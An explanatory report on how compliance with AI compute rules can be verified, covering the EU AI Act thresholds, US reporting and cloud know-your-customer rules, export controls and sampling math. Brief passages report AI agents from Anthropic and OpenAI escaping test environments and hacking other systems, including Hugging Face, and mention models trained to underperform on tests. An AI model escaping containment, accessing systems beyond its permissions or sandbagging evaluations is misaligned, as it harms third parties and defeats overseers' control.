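# Checking Whether Organisations Comply with AI Compute Monitoring Rules

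## What compute monitoring rules require and what it means to verify them

Compute is the computing power used to build or run an AI system, and the word also covers the hardware that supplies it. Since 2022 governments have used compute monitoring rules to require various AI developers, cloud companies and chip exporters to count their compute, report it, find out who is using it, or keep it out of certain countries. Nearly all of these rules depend on information that the regulated organisation supplies about itself, so anyone relying on that information needs a way to check whether it is true. This checking is called verification, and the methods for it lag well behind the rules.

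### Chips, FLOP, training and inference

AI systems run on AI chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). One chip is of little use for a large model, so operators connect thousands of them into a cluster that works as a single machine. They house the cluster in a data centre, an industrial building with its own cooling and a large power supply. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 20,000-chip cluster that draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips.

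A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Total FLOP measures how much calculation a job took, while FLOP per second measures how fast a machine can calculate. The two are easy to confuse because regulators use both. US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and revoked in January 2025, set separate reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and for clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size running at full speed would need 10^6 seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real clusters run below their rated speed, so they would take longer.

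Training builds or changes a model by running it over large amounts of data. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests. A frontier training run is a single enormous job lasting months, while inference is a stream of small jobs that continues for as long as the product has users. Each answer takes very little compute compared with the training run, but the total can be large. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates, now several years old, that put inference at 80 to 90% of the AI workload at the chip designer Nvidia and the cloud provider Amazon Web Services. A rule that counts only training compute can therefore miss most of a company's chip use.

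### Why regulators chose compute

The technical ingredients of an AI model are data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy at almost no cost once it is public, whereas compute comes from chips, which are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues base their case for regulating compute on this difference. Large clusters are detectable because they fill big buildings and use a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable, since whoever holds one can refuse to let others use it, and a chip busy with one job is not available for another. Compute can be quantified in chips and in operations per second. The supply chain is also narrow. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, attributes about 90% of the manufacture of the most advanced AI chips to one company, TSMC of Taiwan. The brief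 also stresses that compute is essential to frontier models, noting that the amount used to train them has doubled roughly every six months for a decade.

Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations, and a narrow model with dangerous uses may need little compute, which is why the 2023 executive order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Thresholds also become outdated as models use more compute. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Sacks, a former White House adviser, objected to a proposed US cutoff of 10^25 FLOP, arguing that so low a cutoff would burden smaller developers. Leading models now take roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times more.

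For verification, a more important weakness is that the past use of hardware is much harder to check than the hardware itself. Sastry and colleagues' claim that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified" is fair for hardware, which an inspector can count. But they acknowledge that finding a data centre does not reveal which models are on it, and that most data centres mix AI with other work.

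### What the rules require

Some rules require developers to report on large training runs or the resulting models. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A developer that undercounts its compute and so falls below the threshold avoids these obligations, which makes the counting method important. In the United States, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies California, New York and Illinois as states with frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

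Other rules concern customers. A know-your-customer check, borrowed from banking, requires a seller or cloud provider to establish who a customer is and who owns it. The revoked executive order included identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Since October 2022, US export controls have also restricted where the most capable AI chips may go. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers these controls, can attach conditions to a sale.

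Most rules that would limit what chips are used for, or require organisations to disclose it, are still only proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four name thresholds, and they would prohibit training at levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Two would also cap the speed of a cluster, at 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP per second. Baker and colleagues list milder options, including a requirement to disclose every frontier model along with its training compute and test results.

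### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring is measurement by the operator (the organisation that runs the chips) or by a company that serves it. For example, a developer logs the chip-hours of a training run, and a cloud provider records which customer rented which chips, mainly for billing. In verification, someone else, the verifier, tests whether the operator did the measuring and whether the results are true.

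The UN board describes verification loosely, as the ability of one party to attest to what another has done. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the verifier must obtain information that settles with high confidence whether a violation has occurred. The stricter standard is more useful because a check cannot verify compliance if it would give the same result for an honest operator and a dishonest one.

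By that standard, there is little verification of compute today. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on compute figures from the companies themselves. None had an independent technical means of testing whether the figures were accurate or whether a company had disclosed all its relevant training runs. California's law does allow for outside checks. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that companies there design and disclose their own risk practices and government bodies have powers to verify the claims, but the state still has to strengthen the institutions that would do the assessing.

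An exporter that investigates its customer is verifying the customer's claims, but the government cannot assume the investigation took place, because the exporter is also a regulated firm with an interest in the sale. Avellar and Grunewald propose that independent auditors review the exporter's customer checks. They would like BIS to accredit these auditors because it has too few resources for the volume of controlled goods, but no accreditation system exists yet.

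Enforcement is a separate step after verification. Baker and colleagues point to the nuclear field, where international inspectors establish the facts and governments decide on the penalty. They also say that an agreement can make an operator's refusal to cooperate a violation in itself, even though the refusal proves nothing about the chips.

### Where the chips are, who uses them and what for

Avellar and Grunewald sort the checks on exported chips by whether they establish end-location, end-user or end-use. The same questions apply well beyond exports, and answering one does little to answer the others. For example, a chip can be where its licence requires while a company on a government blacklist rents it over the internet, and a customer with valid ownership papers can run a training job above a legal threshold.

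The questions also differ in difficulty. Avellar and Grunewald rate ten methods that could be in place within about a year, and the three they rate as highly effective all concern location: visits to the site, surprise requests to send back a particular chip, and timing how quickly a chip responds to servers at known places. They rate both methods for checking users as medium. Of the two methods for checking use, they rate one as medium and rate comparing the customer's stated purpose with its line of business as low. These ratings are two analysts' judgement, and nobody has measured the methods' effectiveness in the field. The pattern is what one would expect, though, because a chip has a serial number and a physical position, while ownership is established by documents, which people can forge, and a computation leaves no trace unless somebody keeps a record.

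### Correct and complete

Verification usually starts from a declaration, the operator's own statement of its chips, customers or workloads. Verifiers can test whether the declaration is correct, by looking for false statements, and whether it is complete, by looking for omissions.

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and declares the jobs it ran in a thirty-day month. To check correctness, the verifier asks for evidence that a declared job ran as described. To check completeness, the verifier compares the total for all declared jobs with the 7.2 million chip-hours that 10,000 chips provide in thirty days. If the declared jobs add up to 5 million, the company must explain the other 2.2 million, which might be repairs and idle time or a job it left out. Even a perfect explanation covers only those 10,000 chips, and the company may have another 5,000 in a building it never mentioned.

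Baker and colleagues divide the problem roughly into four checks: that declared uses are what the operator says they are, that those uses are permitted, that known clusters have no undeclared uses, and that there are no undeclared clusters. The second check is needed because an operator may honestly declare something forbidden and hope that nobody notices. An operator with something to hide will exploit whichever check is weakest, so the scheme is only about as strong as that check. This is a reason to be wary of a scheme with excellent checks on declared training runs but none for hidden chips. Baker and colleagues also note that an operator might combine several violations, each too small for its own check to detect.

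The idea comes from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looks for diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activity elsewhere in a country. For two decades its inspectors concentrated on what states had declared. They learned the importance of looking elsewhere in 1991, when it emerged that Iraq, whose declared sites they had been visiting, had a secret nuclear weapons programme.

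### How much a random sample can show

A large data centre produces far too many records for anyone to examine them all, so a verifier will normally take a sample. Say that a share p of the records is false and that the verifier picks n of them at random. Each pick is a true record with probability 1-p, so all n are true with probability (1-p)^n. The chance of finding at least one false record is the remainder:

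1-(1-p)^n

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies this to records of data-centre traffic. If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. The formula does not include the total number of records, so the same number of checks works as well for a billion records as for a million. More checks are needed when a smaller share of records is false. A 95% chance takes about 300 checks when 1% are false, about 3,000 at 0.1% and about 30,000 at 0.01%.

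The size of each record therefore matters. If an operator can fit the whole violation into one record in a million, 3,200 checks have about a 0.3% chance of finding it. A verifier should want each record to cover little compute, for instance one chip for one hour, so that an operator would have to falsify a great many records to hide a big training run.

The formula assumes that records are chosen at random and that the check detects any false record chosen. For the choice to be random, the operator must be unable to predict or influence it, or to rewrite a record after learning that the verifier has picked it. Aghara, Jarman and Joyce, writing about nuclear inspections, distinguish the probability that a defective item is selected for measurement from the probability that the measurement exposes it. If the check detects a false record only with probability d, then p in the formula becomes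 p times d. In the example above, a check that detects half of false records lowers the 96% to about 80%, and one that detects a tenth of them lowers it to about 27%.

A check can be much worse than that. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men with ties to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the group illegally shipped servers to China and set out non-working replicas with serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. An inspector who only reads stickers has a d of roughly zero against this trick, however many stickers they read. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the machines work.

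Checks can also flag true records by mistake. If this happens for 0.1% of true records, 3,200 checks on a completely honest operator have the same 96% chance of producing at least one alarm, so a single alarm settles little without a follow-up. The formula also cannot help establish whether a list is complete, because a sample drawn from the list will never contain what the operator left off it.

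### Why the operator matters

The checks needed to verify the same rule depend on whether a company owns or rents its chips. A company that owns its chips also holds nearly all the evidence about them. Ansari notes that the metadata cloud providers collect does not cover hardware on a company's own premises, so the verifier has to use other evidence, such as purchase records and electricity use, or inspect the site. If the company rents, its provider also keeps records of chip-hours, network use and power draw, which should match the company's own. However, a customer can split one project across several providers, none of which sees the total.

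At a university, many research groups may share one machine, and much of their work has nothing to do with AI. Climate models and molecular simulations also need heavy computing, and Ansari points out that power readings alone are not enough to distinguish them from AI training. Close inspection would also mostly affect small projects that the rules were not meant to cover. Sastry and colleagues want compute regulation to exclude small-scale and non-AI computing entirely.

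Foreign states are the hardest to check. A state decides whether inspectors may enter, can pressure employees who might talk, and may be able to hide an entire data centre underground or inside another industrial site, although in 2024 Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden in that way. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification because they expect a determined state to defeat some of them. Ansari surveyed the hardware available for verification and found that the devices most necessary for checking a treaty, such as meters inside the chip that count its operations, are also the furthest from ready.

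## Developers that report their own training compute

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer's duties depend on its own calculation of a model's training compute. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that the model will pass it. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate the compute. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, and the guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

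### Declaring a model

Developers allocate chips to a big training run well before it starts, so the Commission expects them to estimate the run's total compute in advance. If the estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, they must still track compute throughout the model's life and notify the Commission if the total later passes the threshold.

The notification must give the compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the developer reached it. It need not include raw records such as chip logs and invoices. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended also including the cluster's specifications, the chips' expected efficiency, the dataset's size, and the shortest and longest planned duration. A regulator could use these details to redo the calculation. With only the two required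 items, it can judge whether the method sounds reasonable and then ask for more information.

A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, but it carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative and fine the developer. The duties then date back to when the model qualified.

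Developers of general-purpose models below the threshold must also keep technical documentation, which the Commission can ask to see. Erben and colleagues explain that this documentation includes the training compute, training time and energy used. However, the Act exempts many open-source models from this duty unless they pose a systemic risk. A developer that releases its model openly and undercounts its compute could therefore avoid both the notification requirement and the documentation that might expose the undercount.

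### What goes into the total

Under the guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training (the main run on a large body of data) and the fine-tuning that follows. It also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (training examples produced by another AI model), unless the data are publicly available. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

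Developers can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers during training. They can also leave out the training of the larger parent model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from the parent's outputs.

These exclusions make the total harder to check. Of two identical jobs on identical chips, one can count towards the total and the other not, because the developer used the results of only one. Chip records alone would not show the difference, and a dishonest developer could relabel part of a training run as research. Erben and colleagues advise against excluding particular techniques because measurements of a chip's activity cannot separate jobs that share it. A developer would therefore need separate hardware for counted and excluded work.

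The guidelines allow a developer's estimate to be off by 30% either way if it is the developer's best judgement and its assumptions are documented. A developer that reports 7.7 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have used 10^25. This error matters only for models near the threshold, and the leading models are far above it.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

The first method starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips (N) by the time they ran in seconds (L), their peak speed in FLOP per second (H) and their utilisation (U), the share of peak speed that they achieved on average:

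C = N × L × H × U

Utilisation is the least certain input. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other chips to finish. Erben and colleagues put the usual utilisation range for language models at 20% to 60%. Peak speed also depends on the number format. NVIDIA lists its H100 chip at 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format and 1,979 trillion in an 8-bit one, so an examiner who assumes the wrong format will be off by a factor of two.

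The other method starts from the model. A language model's parameters are the numbers it adjusts during training, and its training text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model makes a forward pass to predict what comes next, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then makes a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about four. With P parameters and D tokens, the total is:

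C ≈ 6 × P × D

Researchers still use this formula as the standard estimate. *UberWeb* (2026), for example, uses it to compare the training compute of more than a dozen open models. The formula needs an adjustment for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Both *UberWeb* and Erben and colleagues count only these active parameters. The choice of which parameters to count can determine whether a model is above the EU threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, while counting all of them gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

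Developers may use either method. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation, partly because companies need not reveal the model's design or the dataset's size, which they guard more closely than their chip use. The model method, however, can attribute compute to each stage of training.

### Llama 3.1 405B calculated both ways

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from July 2024, for anyone to try both methods. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so the model method gives:

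6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. For the hardware method, Meta's summary of the model gives 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, or 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. The summary is reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page for a smaller model in the same family. At the 16-bit peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second, the chips could have performed at most 1.10 × 10^26 operations. Meta's paper reports utilisation of 38% to 43%, depending on the stage of training.

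| Method | Calculation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Model, simple formula | 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Model, detailed count by Erben and colleagues | Adds operations that depend on text length | 4.06 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, 38% utilisation | 1.10 × 10^26 × 0.38 | 4.2 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, 43% utilisation | 1.10 × 10^26 × 0.43 | 4.7 × 10^25 |

The hardware estimates are 10% to 25% higher than the simple model estimate, which is within the Commission's 30% margin. Part of the gap arises because the simple formula leaves out the operations that relate each token to the others in a text. NVIDIA includes them in its count of the operations needed to train this model on one sequence, and scaling that count to 15.6 trillion tokens gives 4.1 × 10^25 operations. The rest of the gap may come from time when the chips were reserved but not training at full speed, such as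 during restarts, or from chip-hours that Meta spent on fine-tuning.

If Meta had declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, but had given the true number of chip-hours, the implied utilisation would have been about 8%, far below both the usual range and Meta's own measurements. Even at 20% utilisation, 30.84 million chip-hours amount to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. To make the false figure consistent with 40% utilisation, Meta would have had to cut the declared chip-hours to about 6.3 million and account for the other 24.5 million, equivalent to 16,384 chips running for two months.

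### How far the cross-check goes

Erben and colleagues propose using this comparison to verify declarations, and consider it highly feasible because the Commission can already request the inputs. They acknowledge that its main weakness is that the developer supplies every input, so a developer that falsifies all of them consistently will pass.

The other difficulty is deciding how much disagreement is suspicious. Honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, according to research cited by Erben and colleagues, who suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. That limit is too loose near the threshold, because a developer that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP could declare 9 × 10^24 and the figures would differ by less than a factor of six.

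A tenfold gap between estimates can also be a false alarm. In a worked example in its guidelines, the European Commission estimates that an unnamed language model with one billion parameters and 370,000 H100 chip-hours took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, assuming 50% utilisation. The model appears to be Llama 3.2 1B, for which Meta published the same number of chip-hours. *UberWeb* uses the model method to put that model's training compute at 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The two estimates differ by a factor of twelve, although there is no sign that anybody cheated. Either the chips ran far below 50% utilisation or the chip-hours include work that the formula does not count. A large gap is therefore a reason to ask for the utilisation logs before drawing any conclusion.

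Evidence from outside the company would make the comparison much stronger. Erben and colleagues suggest working out chip-hours from energy use, which an electricity supplier could confirm. At the H100's rated 700 watts, Llama 3.1 405B's chip-hours would use about 21.6 gigawatt-hours of electricity, excluding cooling. Published environmental figures may not help. Meta reports 8,930 tonnes of emissions for this model, but the ratio of emissions to chip-hours is almost the same for all three models in the family. Meta evidently calculated the emissions from the chip-hours, so they add no independent evidence. Records from cloud providers and measurements of the chips would be better.

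Erben and colleagues also suggest estimating compute from a model's test scores, since performance rises fairly predictably with training compute. This method needs no confidential data and could help a regulator choose which models to examine. But it is weak proof that a developer hid compute, because unusually efficient training methods would also raise scores above what the reported compute predicts.

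The largest developers are unlikely to break the rule by undercounting their compute. A company would have to underreport a 10^27 FLOP run by a factor of a hundred to get below the EU threshold, and outsiders who know roughly how many chips it has would not believe the figure. It would more plausibly leave a model out of its declaration or argue that the law does not apply to that model.

### What the Commission can demand

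The duties on developers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for refusing a request for information and, under Article 101 of the Act, for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The Commission could therefore fine a developer for a false compute figure without first proving that the model was dangerous.

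The Act lets the Commission, or experts it appoints, evaluate a model through its normal interface or through further technical means, including its source code. An evaluation can show a great deal about what the model does, but the finished model contains no reliable record of how many chip-hours were used to train it. To check that figure, the Commission needs documents or someone who has seen them. It has opened a whistleblower channel, which employees can use to report that a developer's internal compute records differ from the ones it gives the Commission.

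On 24 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected companies to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk and to have the documentation ready. Developers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their additional duties, such as risk assessment and incident reporting. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its model testing.

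No publicly known request or case has yet tested whether a developer's compute figure was true. The Commission's most prominent inquiries concern incidents involving AI agents. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

The number of models may also make enforcement difficult. Erben and colleagues warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 FLOP by 2026, each requiring technical expertise to assess. Their projection was very uncertain, ranging from 25 models to about 2,000 across the dates they considered. A small team with about 2,000 models to assess could do little more than check that each developer's two estimates agree.

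### Models that never leave the company

A developer's declaration is complete only if it covers every model the law applies to, but it is unclear whether the AI Act applies to models that a company uses only internally. The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Andrš (2026) uses this case in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* to argue that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act just because they have not released it.

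The Act's definition excludes models that companies use for "research, development or prototyping activities" before placing them on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers thought this exemption meant the Act did not cover the testing behind the incidents.

The Commission reads the Act more broadly. Under its guidelines, a company also places a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial products might well qualify. One that only helps researchers design the next model is a harder case, because it contributes to products only indirectly.

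The notification duty also counts against a blanket exemption, because a developer may have to notify the Commission before it has finished training. That would make little sense if the Act ignored every model still in development. The counter-argument is that the duty falls on a "provider", which the Act defines as someone who places a model on the market, so a company with no plan to release its model would not be a provider. The Court of Justice has not ruled on this.

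The answer affects the compute count when a company uses distillation. Suppose a company trains a 10^27 FLOP model, keeps it in-house and uses it to train a smaller model that it then sells. The compute used to train the larger model does not count towards the smaller model's total. If the larger model is also exempt as research, the company need not declare its training run. The compute used to generate private training data with the larger model would still count, but it could be a small fraction of all the compute used.

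### Reporting duties in the United States

A US executive order of October 2023 briefly required companies to report compute figures directly to the federal government. Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and companies had to report the existence and location of large clusters. The training compute of Llama 3.1 405B was above the European threshold but below the US one.

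In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to build on the order by requiring companies to report each quarter on any such training run or cluster they planned within the next six months. The Bureau could then have sent them questions on topics such as security measures and safety tests, which they would have had 30 days to answer. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, under which a wilful failure to comply can lead to a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Reports on both runs and clusters would have given the government much of what it needs to compare a declared run with the capacity of the cluster. The reporting duty ended when the order was revoked in January 2025, and the Bureau never finalised the proposal.

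California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, but only to decide which developers it covers. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents. They must also regularly send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. SB 53 therefore covers internal use explicitly, while in the EU its coverage is still disputed. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and a false statement about catastrophic risk can be a violation. No company has to submit a compute figure, so the attorney general would have to open an investigation to get one.

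New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments it closely resembles the Californian law, with the same 10^26 threshold, but it requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and sets up a dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, the evidence companies must provide is about their safety practices and incidents, and the state has no routine way to check who has crossed the threshold. This gap matters less than it would in Europe, because the developers with enough revenue to be covered tend to be open about training very large models.

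Three major federal proposals were before members of Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. According to a comparison that the publication Transformer released that month, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. Blocking a release would be a far heavier penalty for most developers than the state fines. The proposals differ in how the regulator would get its evidence:

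- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so a developer that withheld evidence could be refused.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions of their models that harm others.

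On-site evaluators would be best placed to check compute, provided the law gave them the right to see the cluster's records as well as the model.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two companies have voluntarily given outsiders access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

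Public sources do not establish whether any of these assessors can examine compute records. An assessor with the same access as an employee might be able to see the software that assigns jobs to chips, which lists how many chips each job used and for how long. But companies also restrict this information among their own employees, and the agreed scope of an assessment can exclude it. So far, the assessors have examined whether models and safety practices are sound, which does not require adding up chip-hours.

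Adding this task would take fairly little extra work. An assessor could compare the scheduling records with the company's declared training runs and ask about large jobs that match none of them. This would address the weakness that Erben and colleagues identify, since the verifier would no longer rely only on the developer's own report for its inputs. The check would still depend on the company's goodwill, because neither company has a legal duty to host assessors, and a developer with an undeclared training run could decline to invite them.

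### Efficient models and compute spent after training

Critics of compute thresholds doubt that an accurate figure is worth so much effort. Erben and colleagues respond to the researcher Sara Hooker, who argued in 2024 that the link between compute and capability is becoming less predictable and that smaller models often outperform larger ones. DeepSeek's V3 supports Hooker's point. It competed with leading models when it came out in December 2024, yet by the standard estimate it used a third of the compute that triggers the EU presumption, so its developer could count honestly and have nothing to declare.

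Erben and colleagues accept that efficient models will fall below the threshold. They argue that it does not have to catch everything, because the Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities and impact. They think the threshold's purpose is to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models at any time. That would mean raising it regularly, because training compute grows four- to fivefold a year.

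They also compare a compute threshold with the alternatives. A threshold based on test scores would measure capability more directly, but developers can train or instruct a model to underperform, and nobody can run the tests until the model exists. A threshold based on cost raises arguments about whether to include salaries and failed experiments. Compute has the practical advantage that a developer can estimate it before training and an outsider can check it afterwards.

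The objection about compute used after training is harder to answer. Under the guidelines, a model that its original developer continues to train is still the same model, and the developer should keep monitoring the total compute. Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is roughly 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Another company could therefore use 10^25 FLOP to improve the model, enough to trigger the presumption for a new model, without taking on any of these duties.

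Models can also perform better when they use more compute to work through each request. Erben and colleagues would leave this compute out of a threshold for developers, because it is usually used downstream, when customers run the model. They would count it only when it is part of training, such as when a model generates its own practice examples. The distinction is reasonable for a model on sale, but it fits less well when the developer itself runs a model on thousands of chips to do research, because none of that compute would count towards the training total unless it helped to train a model.

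The Commission's power to classify models by capability covers such cases, but developers only have to report models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Below that threshold, the Commission has to find the model, gather evidence of what it can do and justify the classification itself.

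## Cloud providers that must know their customers

When a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider's records give a regulator evidence that does not come from the developer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes that cloud providers act as intermediaries for regulators. Providers would keep records, verify certain facts about their customers and, in some cases, cut off customers that break the rules. But this makes the provider a regulated organisation too, and someone has to check that it identifies its customers.

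### The January 2024 proposal

The US plan for customer checks began as a measure against hacking. Foreign hackers were renting American servers to launch attacks, then moving to new servers before investigators could trace them. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which required the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on the foreign customers of US cloud companies. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers that train large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) is a proposed rule that combines the two.

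Each provider would have needed a written programme for identifying customers. The provider would have collected every customer's name, address, email address, phone number and source of payment, and the internet (IP) addresses used to reach the account. For companies, it would also have identified the beneficial owners, meaning the individuals who own at least 25% of the company or exercise substantial control over it. Providers could have chosen how to verify customers, but would have had to keep a written description of their methods for the Commerce Department to inspect.

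Providers would have had to verify identities only for foreign customers and foreign owners. A foreign company could try to avoid this by renting through an American company with an American listed as its owner. The provider would still collect that company's details but would not have to verify them.

Providers had to report any transaction with a foreign customer that they knew could result in the training of a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, explains that "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, which the government could infer from wilful blindness. A provider therefore could not avoid the duty by ignoring its own invoices. However, *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, points out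 that providers did not have to look for such training runs.

The provider would have had 15 days to file a report giving the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of chip. The Bureau left the Commerce Secretary to define which models were covered. This was a serious gap, because no provider can tell from a customer's bill whether a model will be good at hacking. The October 2023 order had set a stopgap threshold of 10^26 operations, and a workable rule would have needed a numerical threshold too.

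Each provider would have had to certify annually that it had reviewed its programme, updated it for new services and threats, and kept count of the customers it could not identify. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on whether to also require internal or third-party audits, but did not propose any.

The proposal has never taken effect, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed. The duty to report training runs lost its legal basis when President Trump revoked the October 2023 order in January 2025. The 2021 order is still in force, so the Commerce Department could finalise the identity checks without the reporting duty.

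### The 2026 rules on remote access

Export controls apply to shipments of chips, but for years they did not cover renting them through the cloud. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another law firm's summary, traces this to a 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that the controls did not apply to supplying computing power through the cloud. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore legally rent one in another country.

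Two rules in 2026 changed this. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in January. It allows chips up to about the level of NVIDIA's H200 to be sold to China case by case. The buyer must have rigorous know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list any remote users based in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or with a parent company there.

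The January rule also requires an independent American laboratory to test the chips before each shipment. The laboratory can have no financial interest in the sale and chooses its own sample, but it tests only whether the chips perform as the exporter described. The rule requires no independent test of the buyer's checks on its customers, although the Bureau says it will routinely confirm parts of the exporter's certification by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

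The second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the sender knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that data centres serving companies from these places must also identify their end users.

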